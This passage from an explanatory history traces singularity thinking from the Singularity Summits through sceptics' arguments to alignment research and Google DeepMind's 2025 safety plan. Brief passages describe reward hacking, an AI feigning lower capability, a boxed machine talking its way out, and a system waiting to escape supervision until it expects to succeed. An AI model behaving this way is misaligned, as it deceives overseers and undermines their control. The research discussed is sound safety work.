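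The Summits also introduced people who wanted to build AGI to people with money. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who both spoke at the 2010 Summit, were two of the founders of DeepMind, one of the first companies that set out to build AGI. Yudkowsky helped to connect the company with Thiel, as Hagey (2025) recounts in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, and Thiel became one of its first investors. Yudkowsky helped even though he had by then spent years warning that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone.

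### The three schools

In September 2007, a year after the first Summit, Yudkowsky published "Three Major Singularity Schools" on the blog of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The essay separated three senses of "singularity" and put the Summit's founders in different schools. Yudkowsky listed Kurzweil under accelerating change, and himself and Good under the intelligence explosion.

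A fourth meaning of "Singularity", which Yudkowsky called "apocalyptism", annoyed him most. Somebody reads a blog post about a newspaper article and concludes that some "crazy nerds" expect an unspecified huge event. He also rejected an old Extropian definition of the Singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down, because it only labelled a point on a graph and he wanted a thesis with premises and conclusions.

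The three schools imply different kinds of work. If Kurzweil's curves determine the date and people will merge with the machines, activists have little to do except spread the news and stay healthy until then. The most important work is getting a system's goals right beforehand if an intelligence explosion will start from that one system.

Michael Anissimov took this view further. He was the institute's media director and, according to the Alignment Forum, helped organise the Summits from 2009 to 2012. He argued that Singularitarianism should mean only the advocacy of superintelligence. Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism* quotes a passage in which he wrote that it made no difference whether technology in general was speeding up, slowing down or standing still. He wrote that a technology mattered to humanity's future mainly if it contributed to superintelligence, friendly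 or unfriendly, and that "the rest is just decoration".

One reader asked whether a cure for AIDS was just decoration. Anissimov had said only "largely", but the reader had a point, because a cure would matter enormously to the people it saved even if a superintelligence arrived thirty years later. Another reader objected that a superintelligence would need laboratories and materials as well as intelligence, and that people could keep these out of its reach. Vinge had already partly answered this by arguing that a confined machine could talk its way out.

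Anissimov's position has a clear advantage over Kurzweil's, because the argument about superintelligence would have survived if Moore's law had ended in 2009, while Kurzweil would have lost his main evidence. But without the curves, Anissimov had no comparable way to predict when a superintelligence would arrive, so he had no strong reply to anyone who thought the problem could wait a century.

### Singularity University and the new name

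Anissimov was responding to the announcement of Singularity University, which Kurzweil founded with Peter Diamandis, the creator of the X Prize competitions. It opened in 2009 at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley to prepare future leaders for accelerating change. The university had little to do with making a superintelligence safe, and Futurismic noted that several Singularitarians were suddenly keeping their distance from Kurzweil, hoping to look more respectable.

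In December 2012 the Singularity Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, along with its own name and web address. Kurzweil joined Google as a director of engineering the same month. In January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

Kurzweil and Singularity University kept the word "Singularity", the conference, the predicted dates and the expectation that things would go well. MIRI continued to focus on the intelligence explosion and the problem of what a superintelligence would want. It still aimed at an outcome that was good for everyone, as Yudkowsky's Principles required, but it had stopped trying to bring the Singularity closer and no longer used "Singularitarian" in the strict sense.

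The loose sense of "Singularity" became even looser. In the blog post *Singularity Defined and Refined*, the pseudonymous enthusiast Singularity Utopia (2013) complains that Singularity University treated the Singularity as merely "dramatic technological change". The blogger often met people who thought the Singularity had already happened, and found this understandable because the iPhone would count under that definition. Anissimov wanted everyone to go back to the "original documents", which the blogger compared to the Bible's warning against adding or removing words.

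## Sceptics on whether a singularity is possible and how fast it could come, since 2008

Kurzweil's bestseller introduced the singularity to engineers, neuroscientists and philosophers who had never seen the Extropians' mailing list, and many of them disliked what they read. In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the subject. In its introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, Glenn Zorpette mocked the hope of living forever inside a computer but granted that machines will one day be conscious. He objected to the timetable. A conscious machine in 400 years would be no use to people afraid of dying, he wrote, so they want it within about 25 years.

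Most sceptics since then have likewise accepted that machines could think, but dispute how soon or how suddenly this might happen, or how far machines might surpass people. Only a few say it can't happen at all.

### Whether thought is more than computation

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas used a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue that a person is more than a set of formal rules. Any consistent set of such rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved, yet Lucas held that a person can see that the statement is true. The physicist Roger Penrose added that the brain may use quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Hubert Dreyfus denied that human skill comes from following symbolic rules. John Searle held that a program could behave exactly like a person without understanding anything.

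The philosopher David Chalmers gave the standard answers in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He pointed out that Penrose and Dreyfus both allow that the brain is some kind of mechanism, so even if it relies on quantum effects, or on networks that follow no explicit rules, engineers can try to build machines that do the same. He set Searle's objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine that out-thinks every scientist would transform the world whether or not it understands anything. That leaves the objection that something non-physical steers the brain and cannot be copied. Chalmers has some sympathy for non-physical accounts of consciousness, but he saw little evidence for this claim.

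Progress in AI weakens some of these objections much more than others. Searle makes no prediction about how machines will behave, so nothing a machine does could refute him. Penrose implies that mathematicians have an ability computers lack, so his view becomes less plausible with each hard problem a computer solves. Dreyfus was attacking programs built from symbolic rules, and much of what he said is compatible with the success of neural networks.

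Several contributors to *IEEE Spectrum*'s special report criticised the idea of copying a person's mind into a computer, rather than superintelligence. The neurobiologist Steven Rose called claims that this was imminent "pretty much crap". A superintelligence could exist even if nobody ever copied a human mind, but Kurzweil had tied the two ideas together, so it was natural to attack them together.

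### Whether trends can predict it

The special report also included opinions from well-known technologists. Gordon Moore, whose law was Kurzweil's favourite evidence, called himself a sceptic but said he didn't know why. He noted that human evolution had involved much more than intellect, such as the ability to manipulate one's fingers. Douglas Hofstadter, who studies how minds form concepts, thought a singularity might happen someday but doubted it would come in the next couple of centuries. The psychologist Steven Pinker listed futuristic ideas from his childhood that never arrived, such as domed cities and jet-packs. Others were more favourable, including John Casti, who builds computer simulations of complex systems. He found the idea scientifically sound and questioned only the time frame.

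These objections are mostly hunches. A person can know how to make chips without knowing how hard it is to make a mind, and failed predictions about jet-packs are at best a reason to be careful with other predictions.

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) criticised the method of taking exponential growth, following it to its logical conclusion and calling the result the singularity. Vinge, who wrote the closing article of the same report, partly agreed, and said that using trends for outright forecasts invited embarrassment. He thought they showed only that a singularity was possible, though he also stood by his date of 2030. He borrowed an image from Hanson in which the tasks only people can do are land and the abilities of machines are a rising sea. By the end of the 1900s the sea had reduced a continent to an archipelago, and Vinge asked whether any of the islands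 was safe, a question that doesn't depend on extrapolating a trend.

The science journalist John Horgan estimated the brain's computing speed using the kind of calculation Kurzweil favoured. A quadrillion connections between neurons, each handling ten signals a second, gives ten quadrillion operations a second. Horgan expected supercomputers to pass that figure within a decade, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. But he argued that passing it would settle very little, because nobody knew what code the brain uses. Rose suspected that genes and hormones do some of the computing too, which could make the true figure many times larger.

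If the hardware estimate is too low by a factor of a thousand, making up the difference would take ten doublings, or only twenty years at Moore's pace of one every two years. Ignorance about the software is more serious, because nobody can put a limit on the delay it might cause.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected the singularity to be "a period, not an event". He listed four things any AGI would need: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought this might take ten years or a hundred. The list was based on what AI could not yet do, and language models have since met the second requirement. His expectation of gradual change doesn't depend on the list, so it could still be right even after machines have all four abilities.

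### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a more careful case in *MIT Technology Review* that the Singularity isn't near. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these likely by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity.

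Their main reason was what they called the "complexity brake". As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so progress in understanding it slows. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* cites their example of bird flight. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate the bird flying, because that also requires knowing how the parts work together.

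Kurzweil answered in the same magazine that month. He argued that the brain cannot be as complicated as it looks, because its design has to fit in the genome. He estimated that the genome, with repetitions removed, comes to about 50 million bytes, with roughly half of that for the brain, which is less than many commercial programs. He also denied that software stands still. He said that computers became about 43 million times faster at one standard planning problem between 1988 and 2003. Better processors contributed a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000.

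The second point is stronger, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, and the genome doesn't contain what a brain learns after it starts growing. Allen and Greaves could accept the figure of 25 million bytes and still expect neuroscience to take a century.

But they had tied the date of human-level AI largely to progress in neuroscience, and they judged the prospects of building AI from scratch by the programs of 2011, which they found brittle. Later progress has badly weakened this part of the argument. Engineers trained neural networks to write and converse without first learning how the brain does it, so even if the complexity brake is real, it applied to an approach the engineers didn't use.

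### Could one system leave everyone behind?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff at length in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. They disagreed about whether a single small project could begin as one among many and soon become more powerful than the rest of the world combined.

Yudkowsky argued that a modest change in design can bring an enormous gain in ability, since a human brain is only three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet humans have been to the Moon. He also thought AI self-improvement would be unlike anything in economic history. People have improved their tools for thousands of years with the same brains, whereas an AI rewriting its own code would be changing the thing that does the improving. He expected this process either to stall or to keep accelerating, because steady growth would require returns to diminish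 at exactly the right rate.

In the growth equation from the 1990s arguments, dI/dt = kIᵖ, growth is exactly exponential only if p = 1, but values close to 1 give similar growth for a long time. If intelligence starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year, then after thirty years it has grown about 14-fold if p is 0.9, 20-fold if p is 1 and 35-fold if p is 1.1. A system could therefore grow at a nearly steady rate for decades without the coincidence of p being exactly 1.

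Hanson estimated that the human economy doubled about every 225,000 years when people foraged and every 900 years when they farmed, and has doubled about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. The two changes sped up growth by factors of roughly 250 and 60. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Most people would call that a singularity, but Hanson expected much of the world to take part in it, because in the past other people copied the innovators and traded with them. He thought that a capable mind depends on a vast stock of knowledge and small skills that no single team could produce alone. He explained the chimpanzee example in the same way, arguing that humans pulled ahead when they became able to learn from one another.

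Yudkowsky replied that an AI could gather the knowledge for itself once its basic design was good enough, and that it would have no reason to share its improvements. So the two disagreed mainly about whether progress comes in a few large steps or many small ones. If two or three deep insights provide most of the ability, whoever finds one may pull far ahead, but rivals can buy, copy or rediscover most of a leader's advances if the ability comes from thousands of small ones.

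Neither man's argument relied on the weaknesses of AI in 2008, so higher test scores would not refute either of them. How closely competing developers follow one another is much better evidence, although Yudkowsky could always say that the decisive insight is still to come.

### Limits on intelligence

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh offered six arguments against runaway growth. He still expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, but thought people might have to program much of it "painfully" themselves. Yampolskiy addressed the six arguments one by one in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He had made nearly all of them himself a year before Walsh did.

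| Walsh's argument | Yampolskiy's reply | Could progress in AI refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| A dog that thinks faster still won't play chess | Nobody has given a dog thousands of years of training | Only in part, since AI improves in other ways besides speed |
| Human intelligence is not a special threshold | People, like general-purpose computers, can in principle carry out any computation | Yes, if self-improvement takes off at about the human level |
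| Being good at a task is different from being good at improving | A system better than people at everything is also better at AI research | Yes |
| Each improvement is smaller than the last | Some shrinking series still add up to infinity | Yes, by measurement |
| Physics and complexity limit intelligence | The limits may be far above anything that matters to us | Not the existence of limits, but it could show that they are distant |
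| Some problems are beyond any computer | A superintelligence need not solve those | No |

Walsh's argument, taken from Vinge, that speeding up a dog's mind would not give it human intelligence is a good answer to anyone who expects faster chips alone to produce superintelligence, but few people expect that. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that a machine might also represent problems better, and that an emulated human brain would start with a human's abilities instead of a dog's.

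Both men thought the third argument was among the best. Walsh noted that deep learning had made computers far better at recognising speech and objects, but that these gains had not improved deep learning itself, which human researchers had improved with difficulty. People also find it easier to get better at a particular task than to get better at learning. This was a fair description of 2016, when a speech recogniser could not change its own training method, but an AI that can write software and run experiments has the means to do so. The argument depends on something AI could not yet do, and a machine that found better learning algorithms would be a direct counterexample.

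The fourth argument needs some arithmetic. If the first improvement adds half the starting intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total is

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

and the system never gets past twice its starting level, however many times it improves itself. Yampolskiy answered with a different series, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which passes every limit. It does so very slowly, though. It takes 12,367 terms to get past 10 and about 10⁴³ to get past 100. Unless the later rounds take almost no time, a machine improving in this way would never stop getting more intelligent and would never explode either.

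François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, doubted that general intelligence exists. In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he argued that every mind is specialised for a body and an environment, and that a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not do well. He also argued that most of what people can do comes from language, tools and other people. Since no individual could design an AI alone, he saw no reason why one AI should design a better one alone. He gave science as an example of a system that already improves itself. It had absorbed exponentially more people and money but, in his view, had progressed at a roughly constant rate.

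Yudkowsky replied that brains adapted to the savannah are also good at building rockets, which would be strange if minds were as specialised as Chollet thought. Science is also an imperfect comparison, because scientists have not been able to redesign their own brains. Chollet's argument about the importance of surroundings was stronger. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had just taught itself to play Go better than any human from the rules alone, but a computer can simulate millions of games of Go and can't do the same with chemistry or politics. However, an AI trained on human writing starts with much of the culture that Chollet said it would need. His argument doesn't depend on particular failures of AI in 2017, but broad ability across unrelated tasks counts against it.

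### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit and published his analysis the next year. He thought academics had ignored the subject, perhaps because it sounded so speculative, and he wanted to make it clear what an opponent would have to deny. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

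1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a ban or lack of interest. The timescales are deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Chalmers would have been surprised by human-level AI before 2040, but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

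He defended the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. People might also simulate a brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour.

The second premise requires a method of creating intelligence that people can improve to get greater intelligence. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain has the same drawback, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expected machine learning or artificial evolution to be different, because people can usually improve a learning algorithm after it works. Walsh objected that progress in learning algorithms had been neither quick nor easy.

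The third premise is Good's argument from 1965. Chalmers called Good's unstated assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it fails, a 10% gain might lead to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total of only about 21%. Chalmers thought the opposite was more likely. His one example was that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

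He also answered people who, like Chollet later, deny that intelligence is a single thing. His argument applies to any ability that helps create more of itself, possibly including programming. It leaves open which other abilities would grow too, since programming ability could grow explosively while skill at ending wars hardly changed.

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines themselves, would choose not to build more intelligent machines. When he discussed this at the US military academy at West Point, cadets and staff agreed that their government wouldn't prevent AI+ (AI more intelligent than humans), because a foreign power might then build it first. The article drew 26 commentaries, and in his reply Chalmers kept to the modest conclusion that people should take the possibility of a singularity seriously.

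### Thorstad and the rate of growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, attacks the proportionality thesis. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level, but denies that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through many rounds of self-improvement.

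He argues that Turing is a single example from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. One early example cannot show that the thesis keeps holding for a hundred generations. Using Turing as an example also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of his contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

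Fast growth often stops. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 predicted that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion.

Thorstad's central claim, like Hanson's in 1998, is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the slow fish near the surface are caught first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort. He argues that cleverer researchers would still face this problem, because it comes from the supply of ideas and not from the researchers' ability.

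To see what this does to p, take the formula he discusses from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose the AI does the work, so that effort grows in proportion to its intelligence I, and suppose recalcitrance grows as Iᵃ. Then

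dI/dt = kI / Iᵃ = kI¹⁻ᵃ

and p = 1 − a. Bostrom considered a case in which recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which makes p equal to 2 and gives an explosion. If recalcitrance rises, as Thorstad expects, p is below 1 and the doublings slow down.

His figures for chips don't establish this, however. The eighteenfold rise is in the effort needed to *double* the number of transistors, and the later doublings were vastly larger. Over 43 years the number grew about three-millionfold, so the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. In Bostrom's sense of the word, recalcitrance went down. Writing H for hardware, the effort per doubling rose roughly as H⁰·¹⁹, since 3,000,000 to that power is about 18. If research effort had also grown in proportion to H, the result would have been

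dH/dt = kH × H / H⁰·¹⁹ ≈ kH¹·⁸

which is an explosion, with p well above 1. There wasn't one because people did the research, and the number of researchers did not grow three-millionfold. AI researchers would run on the chips themselves. Twice as many chips could run twice as many of them, even if none was any cleverer. Ideas can therefore become harder to find while growth still accelerates, as long as the supply of researchers grows fast enough.

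Thorstad gives two further reasons that could still support his conclusion. One is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and other tasks. But how fast intelligence appears to grow depends on the scale used to measure it, a difficulty Walsh and Chalmers both mention. In chess ratings, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds.

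Bottlenecks are the better reason to doubt that a singularity would come quickly. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't change, the whole is only ten times faster. Improving hardware means mining materials, building factories and generating power, and a million AI researchers may all have to wait for the same factory. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, instead expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Such bottlenecks limit how fast a singularity could come more than whether it could come at all. Even a tenfold speed-up would shorten a two-year doubling time to about ten weeks.

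Thorstad grants so much about what AI may achieve that impressive machines don't refute him, but measurements could if they showed that AI research sped up as AI did more of it and kept speeding up. He also points out that, if he is right, the slower rise gives other systems time to compete and people time to respond, so anyone who still expects AI to destroy humanity has to explain how it would get the power to do so.

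### Floridi's charge of distraction

Floridi thought that Singularitarians and "AItheists", who hold that no machine can think, were both wasting people's time, and he compared them to rival faiths. In his view, neither view had much to do with the machines people use. He argued that these machines work well because people have rearranged the world to suit them, and that they can do harm without thinking.

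He mocked the Singularitarians' reasoning. It may be true that we would be in trouble if a superintelligence appeared, he argued, but the same is true of the four horsemen of the apocalypse, and neither claim is evidence of how likely the event is. He called worry about superintelligence a preoccupation of rich societies, and irresponsible when there was poverty, environmental damage and misuse of ordinary technology to deal with.

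The joke works against someone who says only what would follow if a singularity happened, without arguing that one is likely. Chalmers and Good gave reasons for thinking it likely, and nobody has done that for the horsemen. Floridi's own estimate rested partly on the state of the field in 2015, when he wrote that nobody had any idea how to begin engineering a true AI. Progress can refute that claim, and every general-purpose system that does intellectual work makes it harder to defend.

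His complaint about attention is a separate, testable claim. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments with more than ten thousand people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk from AI made participants more worried about catastrophe, but they remained at least as concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Because the experiments studied the public, they don't show how governments or donors divide their money, and a pound they spend on one problem can't be spent on the other.

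## How alignment research became a separate field, 2014 to 2026

Goertzel complained in 2010 that he had never found a clear argument that a superintelligence would probably be disastrous. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made that argument at book length, combining the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence with an account of how a single project might pull ahead of the rest of the world. The book became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it to readers unfamiliar with the Extropians.

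Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" because he thought it had been used in too many senses and had picked up unwanted utopian associations. He also did not share the movement's hurry to build superintelligence. He compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb. He thought the sensible thing would be to put it down gently, but there are many children and each has a trigger. Still, he kept many of the movement's beliefs, including that a takeoff was more likely to be fast than slow and that people might get only one attempt.

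In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for research on how to get the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. Many leading AI researchers signed it. The letter gave no date for superintelligence and predicted no catastrophe, so people could sign it without a view on the singularity. The signatures are therefore poor evidence of what the signatories expected, but they made the subject much more respectable. Musk gave the institute ten million dollars, most of it for research grants.

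Many researchers still disliked the topic. In *Transcript*, an interview for the institute, Conn (2016) says that speakers at the four White House symposia on AI she watched that summer often insisted on discussing only short-term issues.

### Restating the worry as faults in learning systems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published the same summer, offered those researchers a way into the field. It discussed "accidents", in which a designer has a task in mind but the system built for it does something harmful and unexpected. The six researchers who wrote it, including Christiano, worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. A Future of Life Institute grant paid for part of Christiano's work. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

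They described five problems, using an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | Knocks over a vase because that makes cleaning faster |
| Reward hacking | An easy trick earns a high score and defeats the purpose | Covers a mess with something it can't see through |
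| Scalable oversight | People can't check the work often enough | Has to tell rubbish from lost phones without asking each time |
| Safe exploration | Trying something new does damage | Puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Uses its office methods on a factory floor |

All five problems have counterparts in ordinary engineering, but some also have precursors in the older arguments. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) connects side effects with Bostrom's paperclip maker, and scalable oversight with the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence. Hibbard's proposal to reward machines for human smiles is an early example of a design that could invite reward hacking.

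The section on side effects shows what changed. One obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for changing the environment:

score = task reward − w × d(current state, starting state)

Here d measures how much the room differs from its starting state, and w is the weight of the penalty. The robot now has a reason to leave the vase alone, but also to stop anyone else from moving it, because the penalty covers every change, whoever causes it.

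A better version compares the room with how it would be if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do more harm than one that finishes the job.

Another idea is to penalise an agent's influence using "empowerment", a measure from information theory of how precisely the agent can control its surroundings. But a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, because it has only two settings. A robot could also lower its empowerment by smashing a vase, since it would then no longer have the option of breaking it.

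None of these ideas solved the problem, but researchers could test them in a way they couldn't test coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal. For example, they could put a simulated robot in a room full of vases and count how many it broke.

Amodei and colleagues thought that discussions of superintelligence were often needlessly speculative and imprecise. They contrasted their experiments with MIRI's work, which they described as more philosophical and rarely about modern machine learning. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016) described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". Neither text argues that the older worries were wrong.

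The five problems mostly did not address Bostrom's fear of a system that behaves well only while it is too weak to do otherwise. A robot that breaks a vase, for example, isn't hiding anything. Researchers began to study deception in trained models only several years later.

The new field grew quickly but remained hard to define. In *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), Andrus, Dean and colleagues wrote that AI safety had workshops at the large machine learning conferences but no conference of its own. They traced the field partly to longstanding worries about a "technological singularity" and partly to the spread of machine learning into critical infrastructure.

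Much of what researchers call AI safety has no connection with the singularity. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that output had grown since 2016. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data. The search ended in November 2023 and left out forums such as LessWrong, where many people who worry about superintelligence publish, so the review probably understates that part of the field.

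Alignment research separated from the Singularitarians without joining the critics who thought superintelligence a distraction. Alignment researchers work largely apart from people who study present harms such as discrimination. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83% of collaborations were within one community. They sorted papers partly by keywords, so the exact figure depends on the keywords chosen, but the separation is large.

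### Christiano's case for a slow takeoff

Work on existing models is most useful if dangerous future models resemble them. In 2018 Christiano published an essay that revived Hanson's side of the 2008 debate about takeoff and gave a reason to expect that resemblance.

He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Output now grows 2.8% a year and takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year, so the world would already be changing very fast before the fastest part of the takeoff began.

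A takeoff that is slow in this sense can still be over quickly. Suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as it does in the growth equation when p is 2. Once a four-year doubling begins, the time left before the equation gives an infinite value is

4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8 years

A LessWrong post, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, points out that a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time than a sudden one.

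He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, and that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect as a good one. He therefore expected worse versions to come first and to transform the economy before the good one arrived. He accepted that nuclear weapons were a large exception, because nobody had a slightly weaker bomb that could destroy most of a city before the first atomic bomb.

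Yudkowsky disagreed, and the two argued about it at length in late 2021. Scott Alexander's summary, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, separates two kinds of objection. One is that progress might be gradual without looking gradual, in which case economic figures would give little warning. For example, regulators could keep self-driving cars off the road for years, or a deceptive AI could pretend to be less capable than it was.

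The other objection is that progress might jump. Yudkowsky pointed out that the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that could fly, rather than adding longer wings to one that almost worked. He also returned to the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Alexander calculated how long a similar jump would take if AI developed on the same relative timescale as animals. The seven million years since humans and chimpanzees separated are about 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals spread, and 1.4% of the history of AI is about one year.

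Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could suddenly reveal abilities that had never mattered. Companies do select their AI systems for usefulness, so if an easy change would make a product ten times better, somebody will probably have made it already. This is a good answer, and it persuaded Alexander not to give the chimpanzee example much weight. But it doesn't rule out a jump, because developers can miss an important idea even when they are looking for it.

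Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about self-improvement. Yudkowsky argued that minds running a million times faster than human ones would not need eighteen months to design the next generation of chips. Christiano agreed that growth would eventually become runaway, but expected AI to be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

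The speed of takeoff affects what researchers should do now. If takeoff is gradual, they can test systems slightly below the human level, learn from mistakes and help governments prepare. But the outcome will then depend on many companies and states, however careful any one team is. If takeoff is sudden, one team might have complete control, but it would need a finished theory of alignment beforehand because it could not use trial and error. MIRI aimed its early work at the sudden case.

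### What Google DeepMind assumes

Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who had spoken at the 2010 Singularity Summit, helped write the company's plan for making AGI safe, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper begins with the plan's assumptions, which are unusually explicit and can therefore be compared with the movement's.

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" plans for a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It sees no fundamental reason why progress should stop at the human level, since it hasn't done so in narrower fields. By 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3,643, compared with a human record of 2,882. That 761-point gap gives the program an expected score of 98.8% against the highest-rated human player in history. Skill at chess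 doesn't show that general intelligence can go equally far, and the paper says its case rests partly on having looked for a counterargument and found none.

They are "highly uncertain" about when powerful AI will be developed but consider it plausible by 2030. A method that needs fifteen years of theory might be ready too late, so they prefer methods that engineers could add to current systems at short notice.

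They also think it plausible that AI will speed up AI research in a runaway loop. The model they use adds something to the equation from the 1990s. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and R the amount of research effort. Then

dA/dt = kA¹⁻ᵇRᵐ

where m measures how much extra effort helps and b measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

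dA/dt = kA¹⁺ᵐ⁻ᵇ

So p = 1 + m − b. Growth runs away if m is greater than b, even though good ideas are becoming harder to find, as Thorstad says.

Economists have tried to estimate the ratio m/b from the history of software. The DeepMind team reports 2024 results from Erdil and colleagues, who found a ratio of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. A ratio of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away, so the chess result doesn't establish that the true ratio is below 1. In four other areas the central estimates were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model leaves out the time that experiments take, which makes its growth estimates too high, and the building of more chips, which makes them too low.

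Surveys of AI researchers are also inconclusive. Most respondents gave at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become ten times faster within five years of machines outperforming people at every task. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years.

The rest of the plan depends on the assumption of "approximate continuity". Shah and colleagues expect general ability to rise fairly smoothly as computing power and research effort increase, but not necessarily over calendar time. If a million AI researchers did ten years' work in a month, ability might leap during that month and still be continuous in their sense. They looked for cases in which a single increase in scale took a model from guessing to more than 90% correct on a task, and found only a few. In two of those, training had used about ten times more computing power than before.

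If they are right, researchers can test each safety method on one generation of models before the next arrives. During a very fast takeoff, researchers would need AI to do much of the testing because people would be too slow. They would then depend on the honesty of those systems, so the team also plans for monitors that may be misaligned.

But behaviour can change abruptly even when ability grows smoothly. A system might get slightly better at escaping supervision with each generation but not try until it expected to succeed. To prepare for this, Shah and colleagues try to train a model to have the intended goals. They also limit its access and monitor it constantly, as an employer would with an employee who might be a spy. They leave the new risks posed by superintelligence to future research.

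The table compares their position with the one Yudkowsky held when he was organising the movement.

| Question | Yudkowsky, 2000 to 2001 | Shah and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Is superintelligence desirable? | Yes, as soon as possible | They expect large benefits from AGI but don't argue for superintelligence |
| When will it come? | A target of 2010, preferably 2005 | Very uncertain, though powerful AI by 2030 is plausible |
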